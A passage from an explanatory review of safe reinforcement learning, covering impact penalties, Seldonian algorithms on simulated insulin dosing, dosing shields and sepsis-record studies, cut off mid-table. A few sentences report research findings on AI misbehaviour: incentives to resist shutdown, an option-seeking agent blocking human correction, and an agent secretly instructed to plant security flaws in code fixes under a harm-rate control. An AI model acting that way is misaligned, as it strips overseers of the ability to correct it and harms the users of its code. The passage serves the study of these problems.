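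The future-tasks method, which the same group published in 2020, adds a bonus instead of a penalty. The bonus assumes that the agent will get another task after the current one, drawn at random from all possible goal states, and it is larger the faster the agent could finish that task. Without a baseline, this bonus encourages interference. In the simplest example, the world will change permanently from one state to another unless the agent intervenes. With γ = 0.99, the agent lets the change happen only if a future task needing the new state is at least 100 times as likely as one needing the old state.

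Krakovna and colleagues (2020) therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If the real agent needs *n*ᵢ steps to complete future task *i* and the reference agent needs *n*ᵢ′, the bonus at the end of the current task is

β Σᵢ *F*(*i*) γ^max(*n*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ′),

where *F*(*i*) is the probability of task *i* and β is a weight. With γ = 0.9 and a reference agent five steps from the goal, the real agent gets 0.59 for that task whether it is five steps away or three, but only 0.43 if it is eight steps away. If the diner has eaten the sushi in the reference world, tasks involving the sushi earn nothing whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to take the dish.

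They prove that this removes interference when the world is deterministic, but the problem remains unsolved when events happen by chance. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of days. The agent should leave the visitor alone on those days and avoid breaking the vase on the others, so the comparison must use the same day with the same chance events. This is possible in a simulator, which can replay the day, but not with a real patient.

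The table gives the average number of interferences (sushi) or side effects (all other columns) per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent had to collect coins without trapping two or three boxes.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
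| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network that approximates it could handle that world but still allowed about one side effect per episode.

### Larger random worlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports the largest test of AUP. The test used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Green cells do not affect the reward, but the researchers scored how much the agent disturbed them. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in a typical gridworld.

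The agent used a single auxiliary reward, a number that a neural network produced by compressing each view of the game. The network was trained on images from random exploration, with no signal that green cells mattered. The agent then spent a million steps learning the attainable value of this reward, followed by 3.9 million steps on most tasks learning to play while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the result with PPO trained without a penalty.

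| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Side effects relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. With this penalty, the agent disturbed fewer green cells than with AUP when removing red cells and when there were many green cells. But it also earned less reward, and usually none in the world with randomly appearing cells.

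These are the best results for an impact penalty that is given no information about the harm, but they are fragile. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. Raising the final λ well above its default made the agent stop moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than using one, the reverse of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues (2020) could not explain why. In the main comparison, they also tested agents in the same worlds the agents had trained in.

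AUP also penalises easily reversible changes only lightly, by design. This works for green cells, which an agent can destroy permanently, but much less well for nausea or dizziness, which pass when treatment stops but matter a great deal to the patient while they last.

### Effects on other agents

All these methods measure what the agent itself could do later. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measure what others could do. When the agent finishes its task in state *s*′, it receives an extra reward proportional to

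Σ_V P(*V*) *V*(*s*′),

where each *V* is a guess at how much someone else could achieve from that state and P(*V*) is the probability that the guess is right. A weight called the caring coefficient sets how much this counts.

The approach was tested in a simulated kitchen that a second agent uses after the first. The table gives the extra steps each agent needed, with the first agent's number listed first. The middle column shows results for a version of the future-tasks method without its reference agent.

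| Situation | Ignores the future | Counts its own future tasks | Counts the second agent's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge left open spoils the food | 0, fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Second agent has a peanut allergy | 0, fails | 1, fails | 2, 0 |
| Second agent cannot easily reach the top shelf | 0, fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the allergy case, an agent without an allergy wipes the kitchen down, which is enough for its own next meal. It also disinfects the kitchen only if it takes the second agent's needs into account. In medicine, whether the agent considers others' needs matters more than the choice between AUP and relative reachability, because a dosing program's own options are a poor indication of whether the patient can still drive or work.

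In another world, however, a high caring coefficient led the first agent to give up so much reward carrying materials for the second that their average reward fell. The method also depends on the guesses about other people, and if those guesses are wrong, the agent may do harm while trying to help. Different people's gains have no common scale. Under some settings, the agent has a reason never to finish, because it receives the penalty for harming others only at the end.

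### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that impact regularizers have more fundamental problems than the choice of baseline.

Their first objection is that doing nothing is often dangerous. If an agent driving on a highway stops acting, it will crash, and a penalty that compares every action with a crash is a poor guide. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) had made the same point with an agent driving on a winding road. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. Insulin dosing has the same problem, because doing nothing leaves high glucose untreated. A designer could use standard care as the baseline, but would then need a reliable model of how it affects each patient.

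Offsetting is also still unsolved. Suppose an agent must open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase. A stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. An inaction baseline that runs from the start rewards closing the door, but it also rewards putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest using the baseline from the start and giving the task reward for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no clear finished state, that a large continuing reward could outweigh side effects in finished states, and that the continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

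A more basic problem is that the size of an impact is a poor measure of harm. In one example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It chooses a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No value of the penalty weight λ fixes this, since a high value shuts down the plant and a low one permits the toxic reaction. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) can give more weight to goals that toxic waste would damage, but the designer must then again specify which outcomes matter. In chaotic systems, almost any action changes a great deal, so a penalty may stop the agent from acting at all.

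The weight λ is hard to set even when the distance measure is good. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job, but a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can act as the Lagrange multiplier of an unstated limit on impact.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offer a principled answer to the question of λ. They assume that the agent starts with only a probability distribution over possible true rewards, and that at each step there is a fixed chance *p* that a person reveals the right one. Until then, the best policy maximises the average of the possible rewards minus

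*p* / (1 − *p*) × (expected loss of attainable value compared with a default policy).

The weight is therefore the odds of correction at each step. If *p* is 0.01, λ is about 0.01, and if *p* is 0.1, λ is about 0.11. (They write that λ grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but by their own formula it shrinks to zero.)

This explains why preserving options makes sense for an agent with an uncertain goal. It supports AUP itself less strongly, because the formula scores gains in attainable value positively, whereas AUP penalises them. The model also assumes that the agent cannot affect when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent that seeks more options might prevent people from correcting it. The result also does not settle which effects are harmful, because someone must still supply the distribution of possible rewards.

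### Learning the harm from feedback

Lindner and colleagues also suggest asking the designer about a large impact instead of penalizing it automatically. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) rely on people to identify the harm once the agent is in use. The agent collects feedback on its actions and trains a model to predict the penalty for similar actions elsewhere. It then plans again, putting the main task first but accepting a limited loss on it, called slack, to reduce side effects.

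Suppose pushing a box across a rug takes 20 steps and dirties the rug, while going around takes 26. The agent then needs at least 6 steps of slack to avoid the side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate this minimum by removing every harmful action and measuring how much worse the agent performs the task. If no route remains, the harm is unavoidable and the user must decide how much to tolerate.

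One study compared several kinds of feedback in two simulations, one with a box and a rug and the other with a car that could splash pedestrians. Corrections, in which a person stops the agent and names a better action, needed the least data. Asking for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions also worked well with about 500 answers, as did asking a strict judge to approve or reject such actions. When a lenient judge rejected only severe harms, the agent did not learn about mild ones. Adding more demonstrations did not reliably remove side effects, because demonstrations contain no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

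The feedback method can find a harm that the designer never listed, but only if a person notices it and the agent's state includes whatever causes it. An agent that does not record the type of floor cannot learn to avoid rugs. The method also assumes that the harm appears immediately, always follows the same action and is not dangerous, but many drug harms meet none of these conditions.

A later paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), learns a correction to the reward from preferences and tests it in several simulations, including pandemic control and glucose monitoring. Removing either of two terms that restrain the correction lowered performance in those two simulations but not in the others.

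### Beyond toy worlds

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have taken AUP's penalty furthest from gridworlds by applying it to agents built on language models. They replace attainable values, which an agent would have to learn for every auxiliary goal, with scores from a panel of weaker models. The penalty is the total difference between the panel's scores for an action and for a cautious default action. After each step they adjust the weight,

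λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the target rate of harm and η is a step size. This is almost the same update as in the Lagrangian method.

The experiments used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels 13 kinds of ethical violation. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. The cautious default is the action with the fewest violations, and the violation rates count only avoidable violations.

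| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent avoided about two-fifths of the violations with no visible loss of reward. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches the target over time, but the guarantee is loose in short runs. For example, if a weight of 1 were enough to force the cautious action everywhere, the bound for a 5% target after 100 steps would be 16%. They also say the method suits frequent violations better than rare catastrophes.

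An agent fixing 300 real software bugs had secret instructions to plant security flaws in some of its fixes. A 5% target held the rate of planted flaws to 5.0%, but it also cut the share of bugs fixed from 29% to 14%, barely above the 12% achieved by always choosing the most cautious fix.

One descendant of AUP works to some degree on realistic tasks, but it no longer does what impact penalties were designed to do. The panel can flag something the designer never listed, but the weight changes only in response to harms that somebody has defined and can detect after each step. The best evidence on harms that nobody has named still comes from the experiments with green cells in SafeLife.

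## Experiments on simulated patients: insulin dosing

The harm to watch for in insulin dosing is well known, but it is hard to show from limited data that a new dosing policy won't make that harm worse. Researchers usually test methods for this on simulated patients, which are equations describing how food and insulin change a person's glucose.

### A guarantee about the algorithm

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposes Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Constrained training, such as the Lagrangian method, looks for a policy that keeps the estimate of an auxiliary outcome within a limit, but the estimate may be wrong. A Seldonian algorithm must also limit the chance that such an error leads to a harmful policy.

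The user begins by scoring histories. A history *H* is a record of one course of decisions, such as a day of insulin treatment. The user only has to recognise a bad history, for example by giving −1 to any day with low glucose and 0 to any other day, and doesn't need to know which doses cause bad days. If *r*′(*H*) is the score, θ₀ the current policy and θ a possible new one, the measure of harm is

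*g*(θ) = E[*r*′(*H*) | θ₀] − E[*r*′(*H*) | θ].

With scores of −1 and 0, *g* is the probability of a bad day under the new policy minus the probability under the current one. The algorithm *a* takes a dataset *D* and returns a policy *a*(*D*). It must satisfy

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over datasets, because the same patient could by chance have produced different data. If δ is 0.05 and 1,000 patients each supply their own data, the algorithm may return a worse policy for at most 50 of them on average. The condition doesn't limit how much worse those policies are. It also compares the new policy with current treatment rather than a fixed ceiling, so a patient who already has many lows may keep having them.

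The general version of the method has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one policy that should earn a high reward and is likely to pass the test in step 3. This is *candidate selection*.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on *g* for that policy. This is the *safety test*.
4. Return the policy if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the current treatment continues.

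With Student's *t*-test, a policy passes if

*ĝ* + *t* × *s* / √*n* ≤ 0,

where *ĝ* is the estimate of *g* from *n* histories, *s* is their standard deviation, and *t* depends on δ and *n*.

Suppose a patient is known to have low glucose on 20% of days under current treatment, and the held-out data contain 100 days on the new doses, 12 of them with low glucose. The estimate of *g* is −8 percentage points. The margin for error is 1.66 × 3.3, or about 5.4 points, so the bound is −2.6 and the policy passes. With only 25 days on the new doses, three of them with low glucose, the estimate is the same but the margin grows to 11.3 points, so the bound is +3.3 and the algorithm returns no solution.

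The safety test needs fresh data because a policy chosen for its good results on the first part was probably also lucky there. The *t*-test assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on it *quasi-Seldonian*. In their test on synthetic data about job applicants, an algorithm that avoids this assumption needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, compared with about 10,000 for the quasi-Seldonian one.

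An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the guarantee, so experiments have to show that a Seldonian algorithm finds improvements with a realistic amount of data.

### Adjusting mealtime insulin

Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes too little insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal trials. One simulated adult ate three meals a day, of random size and at random times. Before each meal, a calculator set the dose:

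dose = carbohydrate / *CR* + (glucose − 108) / *CF*.

For a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate and a glucose of 158 mg/dL, a *CR* of 10 and a *CF* of 12.5 give 6 + 4 = 10 units. Lowering *CR* to 8.5 raises the dose to about 11.1 units. The right values differ between people, and for this patient a *CR* of 8.5 caused frequent low blood glucose.

The experiment assumes that a physician proposes a range for each number, 8.5 to 11 for *CR* and 10 to 15 for *CF*. Each day the simulator drew new values from these ranges, because an algorithm can't compare settings that nobody has tried. The algorithm searched 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of the original area, for one that worked better. After 100 days, only about 25 days of data would come from settings inside any one region.

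Thomas and colleagues had only 27 candidates, so they tested each one on all the data instead of splitting it. If all 27 were harmful and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 75%. To correct for this, they divided the permitted error of 0.05 by 28, counting the 27 candidates and the current policy.

The reward for a day was the average, over every minute, of

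−(*G* − 108)² / 1623 if glucose *G* is below 108 mg/dL, and −(*G* − 108)² / 3246 otherwise.

The auxiliary score used the same formula below 108 and was zero above it. The algorithm had to establish with 95% confidence that this score would not get worse.

The comparison method used the same data, candidates and reward, but returned the candidate with the highest estimated reward. That reward already penalised low glucose twice as heavily as high glucose at the same distance from 108 mg/dL. But readings can rise further above 108 than they can fall below it. The penalty is 1.8 points for a minute at 54 mg/dL and 6.2 for a minute at 250, so a policy that causes serious lows can still score higher if it prevents enough highs.

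In 200 trials at each amount of data, the comparison method often returned policies that increased low glucose. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%, well within the 5% limit. With one month of data it sometimes found a better policy, and with about five months it always did. The algorithm used a rough model of the patient to reduce noise in its estimates. Without the model, it sometimes returned a harmful policy, but in well under 5% of trials.

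The comparison method's failures came mostly from too little data. By about 75 days, at least 95% of the policies it returned were safe, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the same time. The safety test therefore helped mainly by withholding recommendations during the first two months or so, when they were unreliable. This is still valuable, because a physician using the comparison method could not know that 75 days was enough for this patient. A heavier penalty on low blood sugar would not have solved the problem, because with little data the method sometimes returned policies that were worse even by its own reward.

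### Choosing what must not get worse

The time this patient spent below 70 mg/dL started at 1.02% and fell in every trial in which the quasi-Seldonian algorithm changed the policy. Time above 180 mg/dL often rose, and nothing in the specification forbade that. Thomas and colleagues reran the experiment with other definitions of harm, using 32 trials each:

- **Time below 70 mg/dL.** The algorithm still found improvements but needed more data, probably because most minutes score zero under this definition.
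- **Time above 180 mg/dL.** It returned "no solution found" in every trial. This was correct, since all 27 candidates either increased high glucose or lowered the reward.
- **The reward itself.** It changed the policy only when the reward would improve.

With a worse starting range, the algorithm reduced both low and high glucose. These reruns are too small to confirm a 5% limit on their own, since no failures in 32 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%.

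The original score needs less data partly because it counts healthy readings. Nine minutes at 90 mg/dL add as much to it as one minute at 54. In principle, a policy could pass by trading many minutes at 90 for a few at 54, which clinicians would not want. That didn't happen here, but a designer who chooses a smoother score because it needs less data should also report the clinical measure it replaces.

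The choice of candidates also matters. *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a Seldonian Toolkit tutorial that adapts the experiment to an open-source simulator, first let the algorithm choose a region of any size. The algorithm shrank the region until it held only a few days of data that happened to look good. The tutorial fixed this by making every candidate a square with a third of the original area.

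### Corrupted records

The confidence bound covers chance variation in the data but not errors in recording them. In the made-up example above, suppose the new doses actually cause lows on 24% of days, up from 20% under current treatment. If these lows happen mostly at night, when the patient often takes the sensor off, half of the low days might go unrecorded. The data would then show 12%, and the harmful policy would pass. More data of the same kind would make this worse, because the bound would tighten around the wrong figure.

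A single false record can also badly distort an estimate if its importance weight is large. In the insulin experiment, the simulator drew the settings evenly across the range, so each relevant day had the same weight and one false record would have mattered much less. Hospital records don't come from such a design, so some of them can have large weights.

### Limits that fail on new patients

A Seldonian algorithm learns from the same patient it will treat, which takes months of that patient's data. Most constrained reinforcement learning methods instead train a policy on some patients and then apply it to others. Kwon and colleagues tested how well such policies stay within their limits on new patients, using eight constrained algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and several Lagrangian methods.

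Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals every five minutes. For each of the nine combinations, they trained a policy on one simulated patient for five million steps, or about 47 simulated years. They then tested the policy for a week on each of nine new patients, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

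Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83% to 89% of the time on their training patients, but for only 74% to 78% on new patients. Their risk index, which increases when glucose is too low or too high, rose from 3.3 to 4.8 in training to 5.7 to 6.6 on new patients. Kwon and colleagues' safety requirements are more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5, so all seven algorithms met both on average for training patients but not for new ones. The eighth algorithm failed to learn at all, keeping glucose in range only 37% of the time even on its training patients.

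The comparison has two weaknesses. Training limited a separate cost, but the results report clinical measures that correlate with it, so they don't directly show how often the policies exceeded the limit. Kwon and colleagues also trained on a single patient to mimic a shortage of patient data, which is a harsh test. A designer with 30 simulated patients would normally train on many of them, and this might narrow the gap.

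The cost combines several outcomes. Under its formula, nearly two hours at a steady 50 mg/dL use up as much of the limit as one hour at a steady 300. A policy can therefore meet the limit while causing too many lows. In new patients with type 1 diabetes, CPO without a filter produced low-glucose events at a rate of 12.4% and high-glucose events at 0.3%. Separate limits on lows and highs would have kept the policy from trading highs for lows during training, though they too might have failed on new patients.

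### Filtering doses before they are given

Kwon and colleagues also built a filter, or *shield*, that checks the policy's recommendations while it is in use. At each step the filter does the following:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours rescue carbohydrate and discourages all insulin.
2. If glucose is 80 or above, it takes the insulin doses the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size.
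3. It forecasts glucose for the next two hours under each pair.
4. It lowers the probability of any pair whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

The forecasts are switched off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small forecast errors in that range made the filter repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrate. The forecasting model contains several typical patterns of glucose change. It fits a weighted mix of them to each patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

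The filter makes risky doses less likely but doesn't forbid them. It subtracts a fixed amount, such as 5, from the logarithm of a risky dose's probability, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the policy would choose a risky dose 60% of the time and safe ones 40%, subtracting 5 cuts the probability of the risky dose to about 1%.

Across the eight algorithms, the filter raised new patients' time in range by an average of 4.5 percentage points in type 1 diabetes, 7.8 points in type 2 with a pump and 4.4 points in type 2 without one. The largest gain was 14.2 points, for a Lagrangian method in type 2 with a pump. In type 2 without a pump, the filter raised time in range for three algorithms but also made patients' glucose swing more widely, perhaps because rescue meals raise it suddenly.

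Kwon and colleagues also tried a simpler filter with fixed rules, such as stopping insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. The table shows results for the same Lagrangian method on new patients with type 1 diabetes.

| | No filter | Fixed rules | Forecasting filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
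| Risk index | 5.5 | 9.4 | 3.9 |

The fixed rules did slightly better on low glucose and much worse on everything else, so a designer who tracked only low glucose would have picked them.

The forecasts come with a conditional guarantee. If, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours, then a dose whose forecast stays above 70 + ε will keep the patient's real glucose above 70 with at least the same probability. The threshold of 80 corresponds to an ε of 10 mg/dL. The model's average error was 2.8 mg/dL in the main forecasting test, but in a separate test on unseen data it ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL across nine groups and exceeded 10 in five of them. It was highest for children with type 1 diabetes. The guarantee therefore adds little for those five groups, and the evidence for the filter comes from the measured gains.

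The filter made the simulations run 33 to 41 times slower. This matters little for a decision made every five minutes, and Kwon and colleagues ran it on ordinary processors without trying to speed it up. A bigger concern is that it intervened on 28% to 34% of decisions for the seven working algorithms, so anyone reviewing such a system for safety would have to examine the filter as closely as the policy. The filter also couldn't fix a bad policy, because it only reweights the doses the policy proposes.

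Patients don't always follow advice, so this test varied how many recommendations the simulated patients accepted. The filter's average gain across all algorithms and diabetes types was 4.9 points when they accepted every recommendation, and 3.2 points when they accepted either three-quarters or half. These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because Kwon and colleagues report whichever filter strength worked best in each case.

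### Pricing the burden of monitoring

The burden on patients can also be a term in the reward. In *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring*, Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues (2026) consider a service that monitors patients at home and chooses ordinary or intensive monitoring in each period. Intensive monitoring makes a patient's health more likely to improve, but it intrudes more on daily life. They give each kind of monitoring a penalty per period, which a service could estimate by surveying patients, and add a large one-off penalty if the patient reaches a critical state. The program minimises the discounted total penalty.

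Which patients get intensive monitoring depends on the penalties assigned to it and to the critical state. Suppose ordinary monitoring has no penalty, health improves in 50% of periods under ordinary monitoring and 60% under intensive monitoring, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the penalty for the critical state is ten times the penalty for one period of intensive monitoring, the best policy never uses intensive monitoring, even for a patient one step from the critical state. If it is 30 times as large, the best policy uses intensive monitoring for patients at that point.

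Tamizholi and colleagues start the program with cautious assumptions and let it learn the true costs and probabilities from patients. When the program gave little weight to those assumptions, its policy was less cautious than the optimal one at some point in 82 of 100 simulated runs. When it gave them a hundred times as much weight, its policy was never less cautious than the optimal one. "Safe" here means at least as cautious as the policy that is optimal under the costs the service sets. If the service sets the cost of burden too high or the cost of the critical state too low, a policy can satisfy this guarantee and still leave too many patients without intensive monitoring. A separate limit on the rate of critical events would at least make this visible.

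### What a simulator cannot show

Simulations let researchers try dangerous doses and repeat an experiment 200 times, but the results depend on equations that omit most of a patient's life. The diabetes simulators model glucose, insulin and meals, and Kwon and colleagues' simulator also models exercise. None of them models weight gain, fear of hypoglycaemia or deaths from other causes, so a glucose simulator would have missed most of the excess deaths in ACCORD. Kwon and colleagues' simulator represents burden only as penalties for frequent doses and meals, which are a guess about how treatment feels.

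Even the simulated patients' glucose levels aren't always realistic. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial reports that many of the 30 patients in its open-source simulator reach physically impossible glucose levels within hours under any reasonable settings, so it uses one of the steadier patients. Kwon and colleagues adapted their patients from the same library. For type 1 diabetes, they also doubled the speed of carbohydrate absorption and cut insulin sensitivity by a fifth to make glucose harder to control. The differences between methods may carry over to real patients, but the percentages of time in range shouldn't be read as forecasts.

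Real patients also change, and illness, pregnancy or a new exercise habit can break the quasi-Seldonian guarantee's assumption that future days will resemble those in the data. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals and acute stress could likewise invalidate their forecasts. Thomas and colleagues describe their experiment as a proof of principle and say that nobody should use the resulting policies as they stand to treat patients.

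## Hospital records: what was tracked and what it showed

Hospital records cover real patients, so they include deaths, kidney failure and other harms that a glucose simulator leaves out. But doctors chose every treatment, often for reasons they didn't record. Much of the research concerns sepsis and uses MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital.

### Penalties for four hazards

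The AI Clinician, first published in 2018, is a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked how often the system recommended doses that look plainly dangerous. They defined four hazards from expert opinion and earlier research. In the table, blood pressure is the mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, gives a rough idea of how much fluid a patient has.

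| Situation | Hazardous decision | Times the situation occurred | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of excess fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

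Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the system. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The retrained one would have made 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original. These counts come from the training data, so the reduction could be smaller for new patients.

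The penalty is a term in the reward, and nothing in the training enforced a limit on hazardous doses. Festor and colleagues chose 30 points by trial and error because that was enough to change the policy. On the ±100 survival scale described earlier, 30 points equal a difference of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The system should therefore choose a hazardous dose whenever it estimates that the dose improves the chance of survival by more than that.

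Removing those doses from the system's options in those situations would have cut the count to zero, but a complete ban would sometimes be wrong. After some brain haemorrhages, for example, doctors keep blood pressure well above normal.

Retraining lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, which Festor and colleagues call a slight loss. However, only the second value was calculated with a reward that includes the penalties. The drop of 9.5 points could mean that survival is unchanged and the new policy makes about one hazardous decision for every three patients (0.32 × 30 ≈ 9.5), or that survival fell by several percentage points. Separate estimates of survival and hazardous decisions under each policy would distinguish between these explanations.

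The values are also hard to believe. On the usual scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and the doctors' estimated value of 0 would mean that half their patients died. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) used data on sepsis patients from the same database, prepared in much the same way. About 24% of those patients died, and the doctors' value was 52.

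A hazardous decision doesn't always harm the patient. Doctors tended not to treat low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some of the untreated patients were probably already at the end of life. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether patients had worse outcomes after hazardous decisions.

### Medical dead-ends

A list of hazards covers only the mistakes that experts think of. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues use the deaths in the records to try to learn which treatments to avoid. They call a patient's state a *dead-end* if the patient will die whatever the doctors do next.

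Their method trains two neural networks, each with its own signal and no discount. The first receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. The second receives +1 when a patient recovers and leaves intensive care. If *Q*_D(*s*, *a*) is the best total the first signal can reach after treatment *a* in state *s*, then −*Q*_D is the lowest risk of death that any later care could achieve. Similarly, *Q*_R is the highest achievable chance of recovery. A policy π is "secure" if

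π(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 + *Q*_D(*s*, *a*).

For example, if a treatment carries an 80% risk of death even with the best possible care afterwards, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

Every recorded stay ends in either death or recovery, so with perfect estimates *Q*_R would equal 1 + *Q*_D. The second network therefore tracks no additional outcome, but if the two networks' estimates don't satisfy this equation, at least one is wrong. Both networks estimate outcomes under ideal later care, so the method may not flag a treatment whose damage only an exceptional hospital could undo.

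Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 MIMIC patients and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They chose thresholds that separated survivors from non-survivors well, with a red flag at an estimated 25% risk of death and a yellow flag at 15%. To flag a patient's state, they used the median estimate across all 25 treatments rather than the best one, since a treatment may look best only because the data contain few examples of it.

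The test set contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged just over 12% of the treatments that dying patients received, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it judged that 2.7% of the patients who died had already entered a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. These 48-hour rates correspond to about eight patients who died and five who survived, so the flagged states were dangerous, but death was clearly avoidable. Persistent flags were more informative, since about a third of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

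It is much less certain whether the flagged treatments caused any deaths. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 patients around the time of their first flag. The estimated chance of recovery began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that these treatments may have contributed to the decline, but doctors may equally have increased them because they saw the patient getting worse. Against this second explanation, Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors had similar organ-failure scores beforehand, but patients with the same score can still differ in ways that a doctor at the bedside notices. Neither data from another hospital nor a panel of clinicians has confirmed the flags in this study.

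*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on the method by estimating the whole distribution of outcomes and looking at the worst of them. It reports earlier warnings in both a simulator and sepsis records.

### A five-part reward for vasopressin

Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program on the records of 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, then tested the learned rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas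 doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at lower doses of norepinephrine than doctors did.

The reward combined five outcomes: death in hospital, mean arterial pressure, norepinephrine dose, blood lactate and the SOFA score. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and SOFA rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier, to compare the rule with the doctors on each part of the reward.

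| Part of the reward | Estimated advantage of the rule (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Whole reward | 31 (15 to 52) |
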